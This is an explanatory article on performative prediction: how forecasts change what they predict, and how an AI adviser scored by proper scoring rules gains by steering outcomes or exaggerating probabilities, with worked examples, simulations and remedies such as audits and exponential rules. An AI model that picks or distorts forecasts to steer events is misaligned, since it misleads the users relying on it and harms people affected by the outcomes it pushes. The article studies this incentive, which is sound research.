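# How AI advisers can manipulate outcomes through their predictions

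## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A performative forecast is one whose announcement changes the probability of what it predicts. Economic outlooks, election polls, epidemic warnings and traffic predictions can all be performative, because people use them to decide what to do. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the philosophy of language, where "I apologize" is called performative because a person apologizes by saying it.

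Researchers use the term oracle AI for a system that makes forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) presents this design as a way to get useful work from very capable systems at lower risk. But forecasts can also affect the world. If an adviser (the person or AI system that makes the forecast) is rewarded for accuracy, it may gain by making the world easier to predict, even where the user (the person or body that receives the forecast and acts on it) would have preferred another outcome.

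*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses inflation as a simple example. A widely trusted adviser announces that high inflation is likely next year. Households and firms then expect their cash to buy less, so they buy now what they would otherwise have bought later. The extra demand raises prices, so the forecast helps cause the inflation it predicted. A forecast affects the outcome in this way by changing what people believe and then what they do, so it has no such effect if people ignore it or cannot act on it.

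A forecast can also make itself wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert who all consult the same navigation system. It shows a small country road as the fastest way home, so most of them take it and the road jams.

### One self-consistent forecast, several, or none

The reaction function, f, summarizes the whole chain by giving the event's probability, f(p), after any forecast p is announced. The baseline probability, p0, is the event's probability if nobody announces a forecast.

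Suppose that the baseline probability of high inflation is 20%, and that each percentage point in the published forecast adds half a point to it. If the forecast is p, the probability after publication is then f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. An adviser who calculates the baseline of 20% and publishes it raises the probability to 30%, which makes the forecast wrong. Publishing 30% raises it to 35%, and publishing 35% raises it to 37.5%. Further corrections get smaller and bring the forecast closer to 40%. If the adviser announces 40%, the probability is 40%. A forecast that is still correct after its announcement, so that f(p) = p, is called a self-consistent forecast, or a fixed point of f.

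Oesterheld and colleagues give a practical reason to care whether a forecast stays accurate after it is announced. If the announced probability could differ by any amount from the probability that results from announcing it, the user could conclude nothing useful from the forecast.

In the inflation example, the forecast moves the outcome towards itself. A forecast is self-fulfilling if announcing it makes it true, and self-defeating if announcing it makes it false. Chan's example of a self-defeating forecast is an election in which a confident prediction of victory keeps the favourite's supporters at home. In Chan's formula, a forecast near 0 or 1 moves the true probability towards one half. If the favourite's baseline chance of winning is 80%, announcing 80% lowers it to about 69%. A correct forecast is still possible, because announcing about 73% produces a probability of about 73%.

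A single situation can have several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while depositors read the paper before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Their reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The product is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of those forecasts is accurate if the newspaper prints it. The 60% forecast is less stable than the other two. Printing 50% makes the probability of a run 47.6%, and printing 70% makes it 71.8%. An AI that kept revising its forecast to match the result would therefore move away from 60%, ending at 10% if it started below 60% and at 90% if it started above.

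There may also be no self-consistent forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a stylised example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Officials impose social distancing only if the forecast probability of a large epidemic outbreak exceeds 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. A forecast above 50% therefore makes the true probability 0%, and a forecast of 50% or less makes it 100%. Even an adviser who understands the situation perfectly cannot announce a correct probability.

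No forecast is correct in this example because the officials' response jumps suddenly at one half. If they responded gradually, imposing distancing with a probability equal to the forecast, then f(p) = 1 − p, and a forecast of 50% would be correct. More generally, f can be plotted as a curve over the range from 0 to 1, along with the diagonal line on which the outcome equals the forecast. Since probabilities cannot leave that range, the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. A curve without breaks must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and each point where it does is a self-consistent forecast. The epidemic curve has no such point because it jumps across the diagonal.

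Continuity does not limit the number of self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues guarantee exactly one with a stronger condition, which requires that any change in the forecast move the probability by less than some fixed fraction, below one, of that change. The inflation example meets this condition with a fraction of one half. The bank run does not, because depositors amplify any change in a forecast around 60%.

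### The debate from 1928 to 1954

Economists and sociologists debated these questions long before anyone asked them about AI. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are in general impossible, because people react to a forecast and can thereby make it false. He compared the situation to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will wait for him there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can foresee that too, so Holmes has to reconsider, and so on without end.

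In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described the Last National Bank, a sound bank that is ruined when a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that is false at first and becomes true because of the behaviour it provokes. Later usage often drops the condition that the prophecy starts out false. Merton contrasted such prophecies with predictions about Halley's comet, which cannot alter its orbit. In a footnote, he called the opposite case, a prophecy that defeats itself, a "suicidal prophecy".

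Two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, answered the claim that a correct public forecast is impossible. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) reconstructs both. Simon considered election polls. Grunberg and Modigliani considered the market for an ordinary commodity, in which a published price forecast changes suppliers' expectations, which then change the price. They wrote the price as p = R(P), where P is the published forecast and R is the function the previous section called f, applied to prices instead of probabilities. A correct public forecast is a value of P for which R(P) = P. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument about the unbroken curve to many variables, guarantees that such a value exists if R is continuous and bounded.

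Grunberg and Modigliani's result also explains the flaw in the pessimistic argument. A forecaster can solve directly for the forecast that needs no further adjustment, without working through each round of public reaction. *Reflexive Prediction*, their later reply to a critic, describes the endless regress that had made correct public prediction seem hopeless: the forecaster allows for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast, and so on. They concluded that the hard part of social prediction is getting the private forecast right, and that publishing it adds no obstacle in principle.

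This result is more limited than it sounds. As Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster must know R in full, including how far people will believe the announcement. In the inflation example, suppose the public's response is only half as strong as the adviser assumes. The adviser announces 40%, the probability rises only to 30%, and the correct announcement would have been about 27%. Continuity is also not always a safe assumption in economics. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

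The 1954 papers also proved that the forecast exists without giving a practical way to find it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) provides a method that learns from observed reactions. It needs no prior knowledge of the reaction function and works even where that function jumps. It can handle jumps because the adviser may randomise and the forecasts need only be correct on average. In the epidemic example, an adviser could toss a coin to choose between announcing 50% and 51%. Outbreaks would follow half the time, close to the average forecast of 50.5%. Each single announcement would still be badly wrong, so a guarantee of average correctness would be of little use to officials facing one epidemic.

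### How scoring rules reward honesty

So far the adviser has been trying to get the forecast right. A user cannot take that for granted, and cannot easily check it, because a forecast of 70% is compatible with either outcome. A scoring rule addresses this problem with a formula that sets the adviser's payment or grade once the outcome is known.

The most obvious formula for paying an adviser fails because it rewards exaggeration. The user pays p dollars if the event happens and 1 − p dollars if it does not, where p is the probability the adviser reports. An adviser who believes the probability is 70% expects to earn 58 cents by reporting 70%, but 70 cents by reporting 100%.

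Two standard formulas avoid this. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, penalises the squared distance between the forecast probability p and what happened, so the score is −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not. The logarithmic rule gives ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not, so the penalty grows without limit as an adviser approaches certainty in the wrong outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the logarithmic rule is the negative of the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text.

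For an adviser who believes 70%, the expected scores are as follows.

| Report | Simple payment | Quadratic rule | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.250 | −0.693 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.210 | −0.611 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.250 | −0.765 |
| 100% | 0.70 | −0.300 | minus infinity |

Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules the honest report does best. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the adviser's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Both rules are strictly proper. A little algebra shows why for the quadratic rule. If the adviser believes that the probability is q and reports p, the expected score is

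−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The squared gap between report and belief is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero when the adviser reports honestly. The remaining term, q(1 − q), measures how uncertain the event is. It adds 0.21 to the adviser's total penalty when q is 70% but only 0.09 when q is 90%, and the adviser's report can't change it as long as q stays fixed.

The result depends on that last condition. In one of the field's founding papers, published in 1956, John McCarthy explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event, a passage Boeken and colleagues highlight. This assumption is harmless when forecasting tomorrow's rain but false for a performative forecast. In that case, f(p) replaces q in both terms of the expected score, so the adviser can influence how uncertain the event is, and strict properness no longer guarantees an honest report.

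### Influence, error and steering

Whether a forecast influences the outcome, whether it is wrong, and whether an adviser chose it for its influence are three separate questions. The 40% inflation forecast, for example, doubles the baseline probability and is exactly right. An astronomer who miscalculates the return of Halley's comet is wrong but has no influence on when it returns.

People often make forecasts in order to influence the outcome. In an example that Kehrenberg and colleagues take from earlier work, some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can give them extra help. If the help succeeds, many of these forecasts will look mistaken because the pupils graduated, as the districts intended.

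A good record of accuracy cannot show that an adviser has no influence on the outcomes it predicts. Merton remarked that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. Perdomo makes the same observation about prediction algorithms. When an algorithm's forecasts match outcomes they helped produce, an observer who sees only the data may conclude that the algorithm is an excellent predictor and has no effect on those outcomes.

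Steering means choosing a forecast for its effect on the world instead of for its truth. In the bank example, an adviser who wants to calm depositors might falsely announce a 2% chance of a run, knowing that the chance will in fact be about 8%. An adviser can also steer with a correct forecast. One who has bet against the same bank can announce 90% and collect on the bet, even though announcing 10% would have been just as correct and would probably have saved the bank.

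In the formal model, Chan sets a stricter standard and counts any report other than the baseline probability as manipulation, but concedes that this may not work in harder cases. If every possible forecast changes the probability, any forecast counts as manipulation under this standard, so it can't help an adviser choose between them.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, considers a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed, and whose investors will read the answer. Announcing 10% would make 10% the true probability, and the same holds for 90% and, less stably, for 80%. Heitzig does not object to the influence itself, because the founder asked so that the answer could affect what she does. He worries instead that accuracy cannot determine which of the three numbers to report, and that whatever does determine it gives the AI power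 over her company's future.

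## Why paying for accuracy rewards steering the outcome

The founder's AI could give any of three accurate answers, but a payment for accuracy favors two of them. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast of q earns −q(1 − q) on average, which is −0.16 at 80% and −0.09 at either 10% or 90%. An AI seeking the highest score would therefore avoid 80%. It would score equally well by forecasting that her company will probably fail or that it will probably succeed, and the score doesn't depend on which outcome she wants.

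An adviser who is paid for accuracy and can influence an event can earn more by forecasting it better or by making it easier to forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) traces this concern about oracle AI to a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke.

The preference for extremes holds under every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the quadratic one. Suppose an adviser reports p whatever the truth is. Its expected score is an average of two fixed payments, weighted by the event's true probability q, so it is a straight line when plotted against q. Honest reporting earns more than this at every q except q = p, where the two are equal. So if the line slopes upwards, every honest forecast above p earns more than an honest forecast of p, and if it slopes downwards, every honest forecast below p does. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee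 predicting fixed points*, use this argument to show that when several forecasts are self-consistent, the highest or the lowest of them always earns the most.

The scoring rule determines which outcome an adviser gains most from steering towards. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are symmetric, so a forecast of 80% scores as much when the event happens as a forecast of 20% scores when it does not. Under a symmetric rule, the adviser's expected score is always higher when the outcome is more predictable. An asymmetric rule can favour one outcome. Suppose the user adds a bonus of 1 to the quadratic score whenever the event happens. The rule is still strictly proper, because the bonus does not depend on the report. But an honest forecast of q scores q² on average, which is lowest when the event is impossible and highest when it is certain. An adviser with influence would therefore try to make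 the event happen, even if it would otherwise almost certainly not happen.

A strictly proper rule can't avoid the problem by paying the same expected amount for every honest forecast. If it did, a graph of expected pay against the true probability would show a flat line for honest forecasts. Each fixed report would give a straight line that touches the flat line but never rises above it, so that line would have to be flat too. The adviser would then expect to earn the same amount whatever it reported, and would have no reason to be honest.

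Treutlein and colleagues argue that, for very capable systems, the most predictable worlds are more likely to be ones in which people are dead or under the control of a misaligned AI. This claim goes well beyond the mathematics, which shows only that an adviser gains from making outcomes more predictable when its announcements can do so.

### Drift and reversion

Chan works out what an adviser would announce under two simple forms of influence. In the drift model, the forecast pulls the event's probability part of the way from its baseline towards itself:

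f(p) = αp + (1 − α)p0.

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures the adviser's influence. If α is 0, the forecast has no effect, and if α is 1, whatever probability the adviser announces becomes the true one.

The reversion model is the formula behind Chan's election example:

f(p) = 0.5w + (1 − w)p0, where w = 4(p − 0.5)².

The weight w is zero when the forecast is 50%, which leaves the baseline unchanged, and one when the forecast is 0% or 100%, which gives the event a 50% chance of happening.

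To see whether an adviser would announce p0, consider a small increase in the forecast. Let g(p) be the adviser's stake in the event, meaning the payment if it happens minus the payment if it does not. Under the quadratic rule the stake is 2p − 1, so an adviser who announces 80% will earn 0.6 more if the event happens. As the forecast rises, the expected score changes at the rate

f′(p) g(p) − g′(p) (p − f(p)).

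The first term is the gain from moving the outcome. It multiplies the adviser's stake by f′(p), the extra probability that each unit of forecast adds to the event. The second term is the loss from misreporting. It multiplies the gap between the announced and the resulting probability by g′(p), the rate at which the stake grows with the forecast. If the adviser has no influence, the first term is zero and the adviser does best by closing the gap, as strict properness requires.

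Chan considers symmetric rules, under which the stake is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. In the drift model, announcing p0 leaves the probability at p0, so the misreporting cost is zero and the score changes at the rate α g(p0) as the announcement rises from p0. This rate is positive if p0 is above 50% and negative if it is below, so the adviser earns more by announcing slightly more than p0 in the first case and slightly less in the second.

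Reversion has the opposite effect. Suppose again that p0 is above one half. Announcing it lowers the event's probability, so the forecast turns out too high and a slightly lower one would be more accurate. A lower forecast also weakens the pull towards one half, which makes the event more likely and so more predictable. Both effects reward the adviser for announcing less than p0. Chan adds audits to both models, but p0 is still not the adviser's best report, because the expected penalty for a very small departure from it is negligible next to the gain.

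This argument rules out every baseline except 0, 0.5 and 1, but it does not show that p0 is always the best report in those cases. Under drift, if an event is already certain, the adviser's best report is 100%. Under reversion, announcing 100% for a candidate who was certain to win cuts the candidate's chance to 50%. Without audits, the forecast with the highest expected quadratic score is then about 72%, which leaves the candidate with a 91% chance. Under drift, 50% is not always the best report for an event with an even chance. If α is 0.8, announcing 100% raises the event's probability to 90% and improves the expected quadratic score from −0.25 to −0.10.

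### A worked example

In the drift model with a baseline of 70%, an α of 0.25, the quadratic rule and no audits, the expected penalty has the two parts introduced earlier, one for the forecast's error and one for the event's uncertainty.

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Penalty for error | Penalty for uncertainty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2100 | −0.2100 |
| 75% | 71.25% | 0.0014 | 0.2048 | −0.2062 |
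| 80% | 72.5% | 0.0056 | 0.1994 | −0.2050 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | −0.2100 |
| 100% | 77.5% | 0.0506 | 0.1744 | −0.2250 |

The adviser's expected score is highest when it announces 80%. The event's probability then rises to only 72.5%, so the forecast is off by 7.5 percentage points, but the expected score is −0.205, compared with −0.21 for the baseline. Exaggeration raises the score at first because the penalty for error depends on the square of the gap, which is tiny when the gap is small, while the uncertainty falls almost in proportion to the change in the forecast. Beyond 80%, the extra penalty for error outweighs the gain from lower uncertainty.

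In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call these two ways of predicting well "learning" and "steering". They score a new forecast against the world as it stands, then add whatever the forecast gains by changing that world. If the event's probability stayed at 70%, announcing 80% would score −0.22, which is 0.01 less than announcing 70%. Raising the probability to 72.5% adds 0.015, so the adviser gains 0.005 overall despite describing the original situation less accurately.

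Half a hundredth of a point is a small reward, but the exaggeration grows quickly with influence. For any α below one half, Chan gives the best report in this setting as

p0 + α(2p0 − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or as 0 or 1 if the formula goes past the end of the range. With a baseline of 70%, the formula reaches 100% when α is 0.375. The adviser then announces a certainty, although the event has only an 81% chance of happening. A reader of the post by Treutlein and colleagues suggested that the same trade-off could explain why people are often overconfident: if confidence helps a person succeed, it pays to be somewhat more confident than the facts warrant.

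### False reports and changed outcomes

The adviser in the worked example gives a false forecast and makes the event more likely. The user might object to either, and each harm can occur without the other.

In the inflation example, the self-consistent forecast of 40% has an expected quadratic score of −0.24. But the adviser can get −0.20, the highest possible expected score, by announcing that there is no chance of high inflation. This gives households a false forecast but doesn't affect the economy, because the true probability is then 20%, the same as if the adviser had said nothing.

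The bank example shows the reverse. A newspaper that prints a 90% chance of a run gives an accurate forecast, but it makes a run far more likely than the equally accurate forecast of 10% would have.

A false report harms the user who relies on it, while a changed outcome can also harm people who never saw the forecast. This matters for any remedy because a rule that ensured perfect honesty would recommend 40% in the inflation example, increasing the risk that the households wanted to avoid.

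### When the correct forecast does not pay best

Chan's two formulas don't settle whether other forms of influence, or other scoring rules, would reward steering less. Oesterheld and colleagues allow the reaction function to take almost any form. They ask whether the performatively optimal forecast, the one with the highest expected score after accounting for its own influence, is self-consistent.

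The first result is that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function under which that forecast is the only self-consistent one, yet some other forecast has a higher expected score. The proof starts with an adviser whose announcements always make the event exactly as likely as announced. Every forecast is then self-consistent, and some extreme forecast has a higher expected score than the chosen one. The proof then weakens the adviser's influence very slightly, so that the chosen forecast is still exactly right but any other moves the event's probability only almost to the announced value. This hardly changes the expected scores, so the extreme forecast still scores higher.

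For example, suppose the chosen forecast is 70% and the reaction function is f(p) = 0.9p + 0.07. An adviser who announces 70% is right and expects a quadratic score of −0.21. One who announces 100% is wrong, because the event then has a 97% chance, but expects a higher score of −0.03. Having only one self-consistent forecast prevents the adviser from choosing between several accurate answers, but the adviser still has an incentive to steer the outcome.

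The second result shows that a self-consistent forecast is almost never the best one for the adviser. A self-consistent forecast matches the probability that results from announcing it, so the marginal penalty for misreporting is zero at that point. The forecast can be the best one only if the marginal gain from moving the outcome is also zero there. This requires either that a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event at that point, or that the adviser has no stake in the event there, which under a symmetric rule means that the forecast is 50%. If the reaction function is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, each of these coincidences has probability zero. The result doesn't cover forecasts of 0 and 1, which can be both self-consistent and best. It also doesn't establish how large the error is, so the best forecast may usually be very close even though it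 is almost never exactly right.

In the bank example, the highest-scoring forecast can be far from what depositors would want. Under the quadratic rule, an accurate forecast of either 10% or 90% has an expected score of −0.09. But with the reaction function that Oesterheld and colleagues give, an adviser who announces that a run is certain makes the probability of a run 94.6% and expects a score of −0.054, which is higher than for any other forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, which gives an infinite penalty for a wrong claim of certainty, the best forecast is about 97%, and the chance of a run is then about 94%. In both cases the adviser overstates the risk of a run, most of which its own forecast created.

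Treutlein and colleagues explain the incentive by comparing the adviser to a trader. A proper scoring rule is equivalent to a market that offers the adviser securities at rising prices. Each security pays one dollar if the event happens. A trader who can't influence the event buys until the price matches its probability, which reveals an honest forecast. But a trader who already holds many securities wants the event to happen. If buying another one at a small loss makes the event more likely, the purchase raises the value of those the trader already holds. Treutlein and colleagues compare this to someone buying their own digital collectibles at high prices to generate excitement about the rest.

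An adviser with no goals of its own can still behave like an agent that has them, because a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities also gives the adviser a stake in whether the event happens. This is a problem for the original argument for oracle AI, which assumed that a system that only makes forecasts has no reason to interfere with the world.

### How large the error can be

The rate at which the score changes also gives the size of the error. Unless the best forecast is 0 or 1, the gain from moving the outcome and the cost of misreporting must balance, which means that

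p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The left side is the error. On the right, f′(p) is the adviser's influence, and the error grows in proportion to it. The stake g(p) is what the adviser stands to gain if the event happens. g′(p) measures how quickly the penalty for misreporting grows, so a rule that punishes small departures more heavily allows less steering.

Under the quadratic rule, the right side is the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from one half. In the worked example, the error is 0.25 × 0.3, or 7.5 points. A forecast can't be more than 50 points from one half, so the error can't exceed half the adviser's influence. If the event's probability moves by at most a quarter of a point for each point the forecast moves, the forecast can be wrong by up to 12.5 points. For the logarithmic rule, Treutlein and colleagues calculate a limit of about 0.22 times the influence, or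 5.5 points in the same case. The logarithmic rule's penalties rise steeply near 0 and 1, where the stake is largest.

The best-paid forecast can differ from the self-consistent one by more than its error. Suppose the self-consistent forecast is 70%, but the adviser announces 80%, which raises the event's probability to 72.5%. The error is then 7.5 points, instead of the 10 points it would have been if the probability had stayed at 70%. If L is the largest amount by which the probability moves for each unit of change in the forecast, and L is below one, the distance between the two forecasts is at most the error divided by 1 − L. In this example L is 0.25, so the maximum distance is 7.5 divided by 0.75, or the full 10 points.

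This second limit grows without bound as L approaches one, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no useful limit remains. In their example, the only self-consistent forecast is 80%, but the event's probability falls by almost one percentage point for each point the forecast is lowered. An adviser who announces 0% reduces the probability to 2.4%, so the forecast is nearly accurate and scores −0.024 under the quadratic rule, compared with −0.16 for the honest forecast.

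A user who does not know how people will react has little basis for choosing among the standard rules to reduce the error. When the user judges forecasts by their self-consistency, the logarithmic rule has a smaller maximum error than the quadratic rule. Chan judges forecasts by their distance from the baseline, and compared the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules numerically (the spherical rule is also standard and strictly proper). Under reversion, the quadratic and spherical rules kept forecasts closer to the baseline than the logarithmic rule did. Under drift, no rule was closest for every baseline. Users could also turn to specially designed rules, but those bring complications of their own.

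### What the simulations found

A bound gives only the worst case, so Oesterheld and colleagues also computed the forecasts that maximize expected score. For events with two outcomes, they assumed that influence is linear and varied both its strength and where the self-consistent forecast lay. Under the quadratic scoring rule, the largest errors they found matched the bound for every influence strength up to one half, so the bound cannot be tightened in that range. Errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common, and some were sizeable even when influence was weak.

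Once the adviser's influence exceeds one half, the largest error shrinks again, because the adviser can't announce more than 100% and stronger influence brings the event's probability closer to the announced one. This is why the forecast that moved an event from 70% to 97% was wrong by only 3 points. Someone who monitored only the accuracy of forecasts might conclude that the problem had eased when the adviser's power over outcomes was greatest.

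For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random reaction functions. Each consisted of five randomly drawn probability distributions, one for each outcome the adviser could announce as certain. If the adviser announced a mixture, the result was the average of the five distributions, weighted by the announced probabilities. They stopped 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes, which left 948.

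In these cases, the best-paid forecast had a mean inaccuracy of 0.100 and a mean distance of 0.152 from the self-consistent forecast. Both measures are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. For example, a forecast that put 7 percentage points too many on one outcome and 7 too few on another would have an inaccuracy of about 0.100, and a distance of 0.152 corresponds to about 11 points each way. Inaccuracy varied widely, with a quarter of the cases below 0.042 and a quarter above 0.138.

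The general bound was far too high here, averaging about five times the actual inaccuracy. A sharper version, which accounts for how far the announced forecast is from treating all five outcomes as equally likely, exceeded the actual inaccuracy by only 0.064 on average, but the user cannot calculate it until the forecast arrives. Inaccuracy correlated more closely with the location of the self-consistent forecast (0.41) than with the strength of the adviser's influence (0.31). When one outcome was already likely, the adviser had more to gain by exaggerating its probability.

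These averages don't show how inaccurate a real economic or epidemic forecast would be, because they depend on how the simulation drew its reaction functions. Those functions were linear and often gave the adviser a great deal of influence, whereas people's responses to a real forecast may be weak, uneven or abrupt. The simulated adviser is also given the exact reaction function, makes a single forecast, and maximizes only its expected score. Some of these simplifications may understate the problem. Treutlein and colleagues point out that one yes-or-no forecast may change little, while the influence of a system that makes many forecasts could accumulate. The simulation doesn't test whether any trained system maximizes its score in this way, which is an empirical question.

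### Two standards of honesty

Chan agrees with Oesterheld and colleagues that strictly proper rules fail, but they define an honest report differently. For Chan, the honest report is the baseline p0, which describes the world as it would have been without a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues instead treat a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it correctly describes the world in which people have heard it.

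In the drift model, the two standards agree. Announcing p0 leaves the probability at p0, and no other forecast is self-consistent as long as α is below one. This agreement comes from Chan's formula and does not hold for self-reinforcing forecasts in general. In the inflation example, the forecast also pushes the outcome in its own direction, but the baseline is 20% and the self-consistent forecast is 40%.

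The two standards usually differ under reversion. Suppose the user pays the adviser by the quadratic rule, and a candidate has a 70% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast.

| Forecast | Announced | Resulting probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.0% | 66.8% | −0.223 |
| Self-consistent | 67.5% | 67.5% | −0.219 |
| Best-paid | 64.8% | 68.3% | −0.218 |

An adviser who is honest by Chan's standard publishes a forecast that is wrong once voters have reacted to it. The standard of Oesterheld and colleagues produces a correct forecast, but publishing it lowers the candidate's chances by 2.5 points. The forecast that pays the adviser most meets neither standard and has the largest error of the three, but it leaves the candidate's chances closest to the original 70%.

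## Correcting the payment

In all these examples the adviser steers because its payment formula rewards steering, and the user chooses the formula. The simplest remedy would be a better formula, or an extra penalty that cancels the gain from steering. The user would still ask one question and receive one probability, and would need to know that the adviser responds to its payment but not how it works.

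In the drift model, the user can correct the quadratic rule exactly by deducting α(p − 0.5)² from the adviser's score, an amount that grows as the forecast p moves away from one half. The adviser's expected score is then −(1 − α)(p − p0)² plus a term that does not depend on p, so the best report is the baseline probability p0, whatever its value. In the running example, where the baseline is 70% and α is 0.25, the deduction moves the best report from 80% to 70%.

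This deduction works only if the user knows α. If the forecast has no influence, the deduction leads an adviser who believes 70% to announce 66%. Adding a deduction of this general kind is called regularisation, and in machine learning it can bring performative predictions closer to self-consistent ones. Oesterheld and colleagues reject it for probability forecasts because the adjusted rule stops rewarding honesty even about events that the forecast cannot affect. Correcting the payment without knowing how people will react is harder.

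### Audits and flat fees

One option is to check up on the adviser. If a financial institution misreports a key economic figure, Chan points out, investigators can subpoena its documents. In Chan's model the adviser pays a fine if an audit finds a misreport, and the chance of that rises with the distance between the forecast and the baseline. In the version that Chan solves exactly, the expected penalty is

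(sc/2)(p − p0)²,

where c is the fine and s, a number from 0 to 2, is the sensitivity of the audit. Even at the highest sensitivity, an adviser who is 10 percentage points off has only a 1% chance of failing.

Under the quadratic rule and the drift model, the adviser's best report is then

p0 + α(2p0 − 1)/(sc + 2 − 4α),

or 0 or 1 if the formula goes past the end of the range. The audit appears only in the denominator, so it shrinks the exaggeration without changing its direction. In the running example, setting sc to 2 cuts the announced figure from 80% to about 73.3%. The table below assumes the most sensitive audit. A fine of 1 equals the whole difference between the best and the worst possible quadratic scores.

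| Fine | Best-paid forecast | Resulting probability | Gain over announcing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 72.5% | 0.0050 |
| 1 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 0.0017 |
| 4.5 | 71.0% | 70.3% | 0.0005 |
| 49.5 | 70.1% | 70.0% | 0.00005 |

Audits matter more when the adviser has a lot of influence. When α is 0.8, an unaudited adviser gains by announcing that an even-chance event is certain. Once sc exceeds 1.2, the best report for that event is 50% again. The formula holds only if sc exceeds 4α − 2, which is always true when α is below one half.

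The adviser in the last row of the table still exaggerates, and no finite fine would make it fully honest. Halving a small exaggeration roughly halves the adviser's gain but cuts the expected fine to a quarter, so the gain from a small enough exaggeration always exceeds the expected fine.

This result depends on how lenient the audit is towards small errors. If the chance of failing equaled the distance from the baseline, instead of its square, any fine above 0.1 would make 70% the best report in the running example. But the auditors would then have to catch an error of a tenth of a percentage point one time in a thousand, while Chan's most sensitive audit catches it one time in a million.

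Chan's own solution is to replace payment for accuracy with a flat fee and keep the same audits. The adviser then has no stake in the event, and only the expected fine depends on its report. The expected fine is lowest at p0, so any fine above zero is enough to make p0 the adviser's best report. The flat fee alone isn't strictly proper, because without audits the adviser would earn the same whatever it reported. The adviser also has no reason to learn more than it needs to pass an audit, a problem Chan leaves for later work.

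A more basic problem is that the chance of failing the audit depends on p0, the number the user is trying to buy. Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as the true one. An auditor who could tell them apart by studying the economy could publish the baseline and save the fee. The subpoena example avoids this circularity because the investigators look for evidence of what the institution believed. Audits therefore suit organisations that record their private estimates.

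Chan also says it is unclear how anyone would penalize an algorithm for failing an audit. A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward the system receives in training. Detecting misreporting may be harder than punishing it, because an AI adviser may leave no evidence equivalent to a subpoenaed document.

Even a perfect audit would only hold the adviser to the baseline. In the inflation example, the user would be paying for a forecast of 20% that everyone involved knew was wrong.

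### Exponential scoring rules

Oesterheld and colleagues look for a scoring rule that works without auditors. The error in the forecast that pays the adviser most equals the adviser's influence multiplied by the ratio g(p)/g′(p), which depends only on the adviser's stake in the event. The user can't control the influence but can choose the stake.

An exponential stake makes the error as small as the user likes. If g(p) = exp(Kp), the ratio g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K at every forecast. When the event's probability never moves by more than L for each unit of change in the forecast, the error can't exceed L/K. The user therefore needs only an upper limit on the adviser's influence, and can then pick a K to suit. A payment with this stake is

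exp(Kp) × (1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens, and

exp(Kp) × (1/K − p) if it does not.

This rule is strictly proper. In the running example with K = 25, the adviser announces 71.3%, and the event then has a probability of 70.3%. The error is 1 point, compared with 7.5 points under the quadratic rule.

The problem is the size of the payments. With a K of 25, a given misreport costs the adviser about 270,000 times as much when the true probability is 75% as when it is 25%. A misreport that costs one cent at 25% therefore costs about $2,700 at 75%. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point requires a K of 250, and a misreport then costs more than a billion billion times as much at 67% as at 50%.

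Oesterheld and colleagues doubt that anyone could use such a rule. Nobody will pay a human adviser millions of dollars for accurate predictions near two thirds and a few cents for accurate predictions near one half. An AI system trained on the rule might learn to predict well near two thirds and badly near one half, because errors near one half would hardly affect its score.

A cleverer design would not help, because every rule with the same guarantee provably has stakes that vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among probabilities between one quarter and three quarters. The ratio g(p)/g′(p) stays small only if the stake grows quickly relative to its size, and a quantity that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially.

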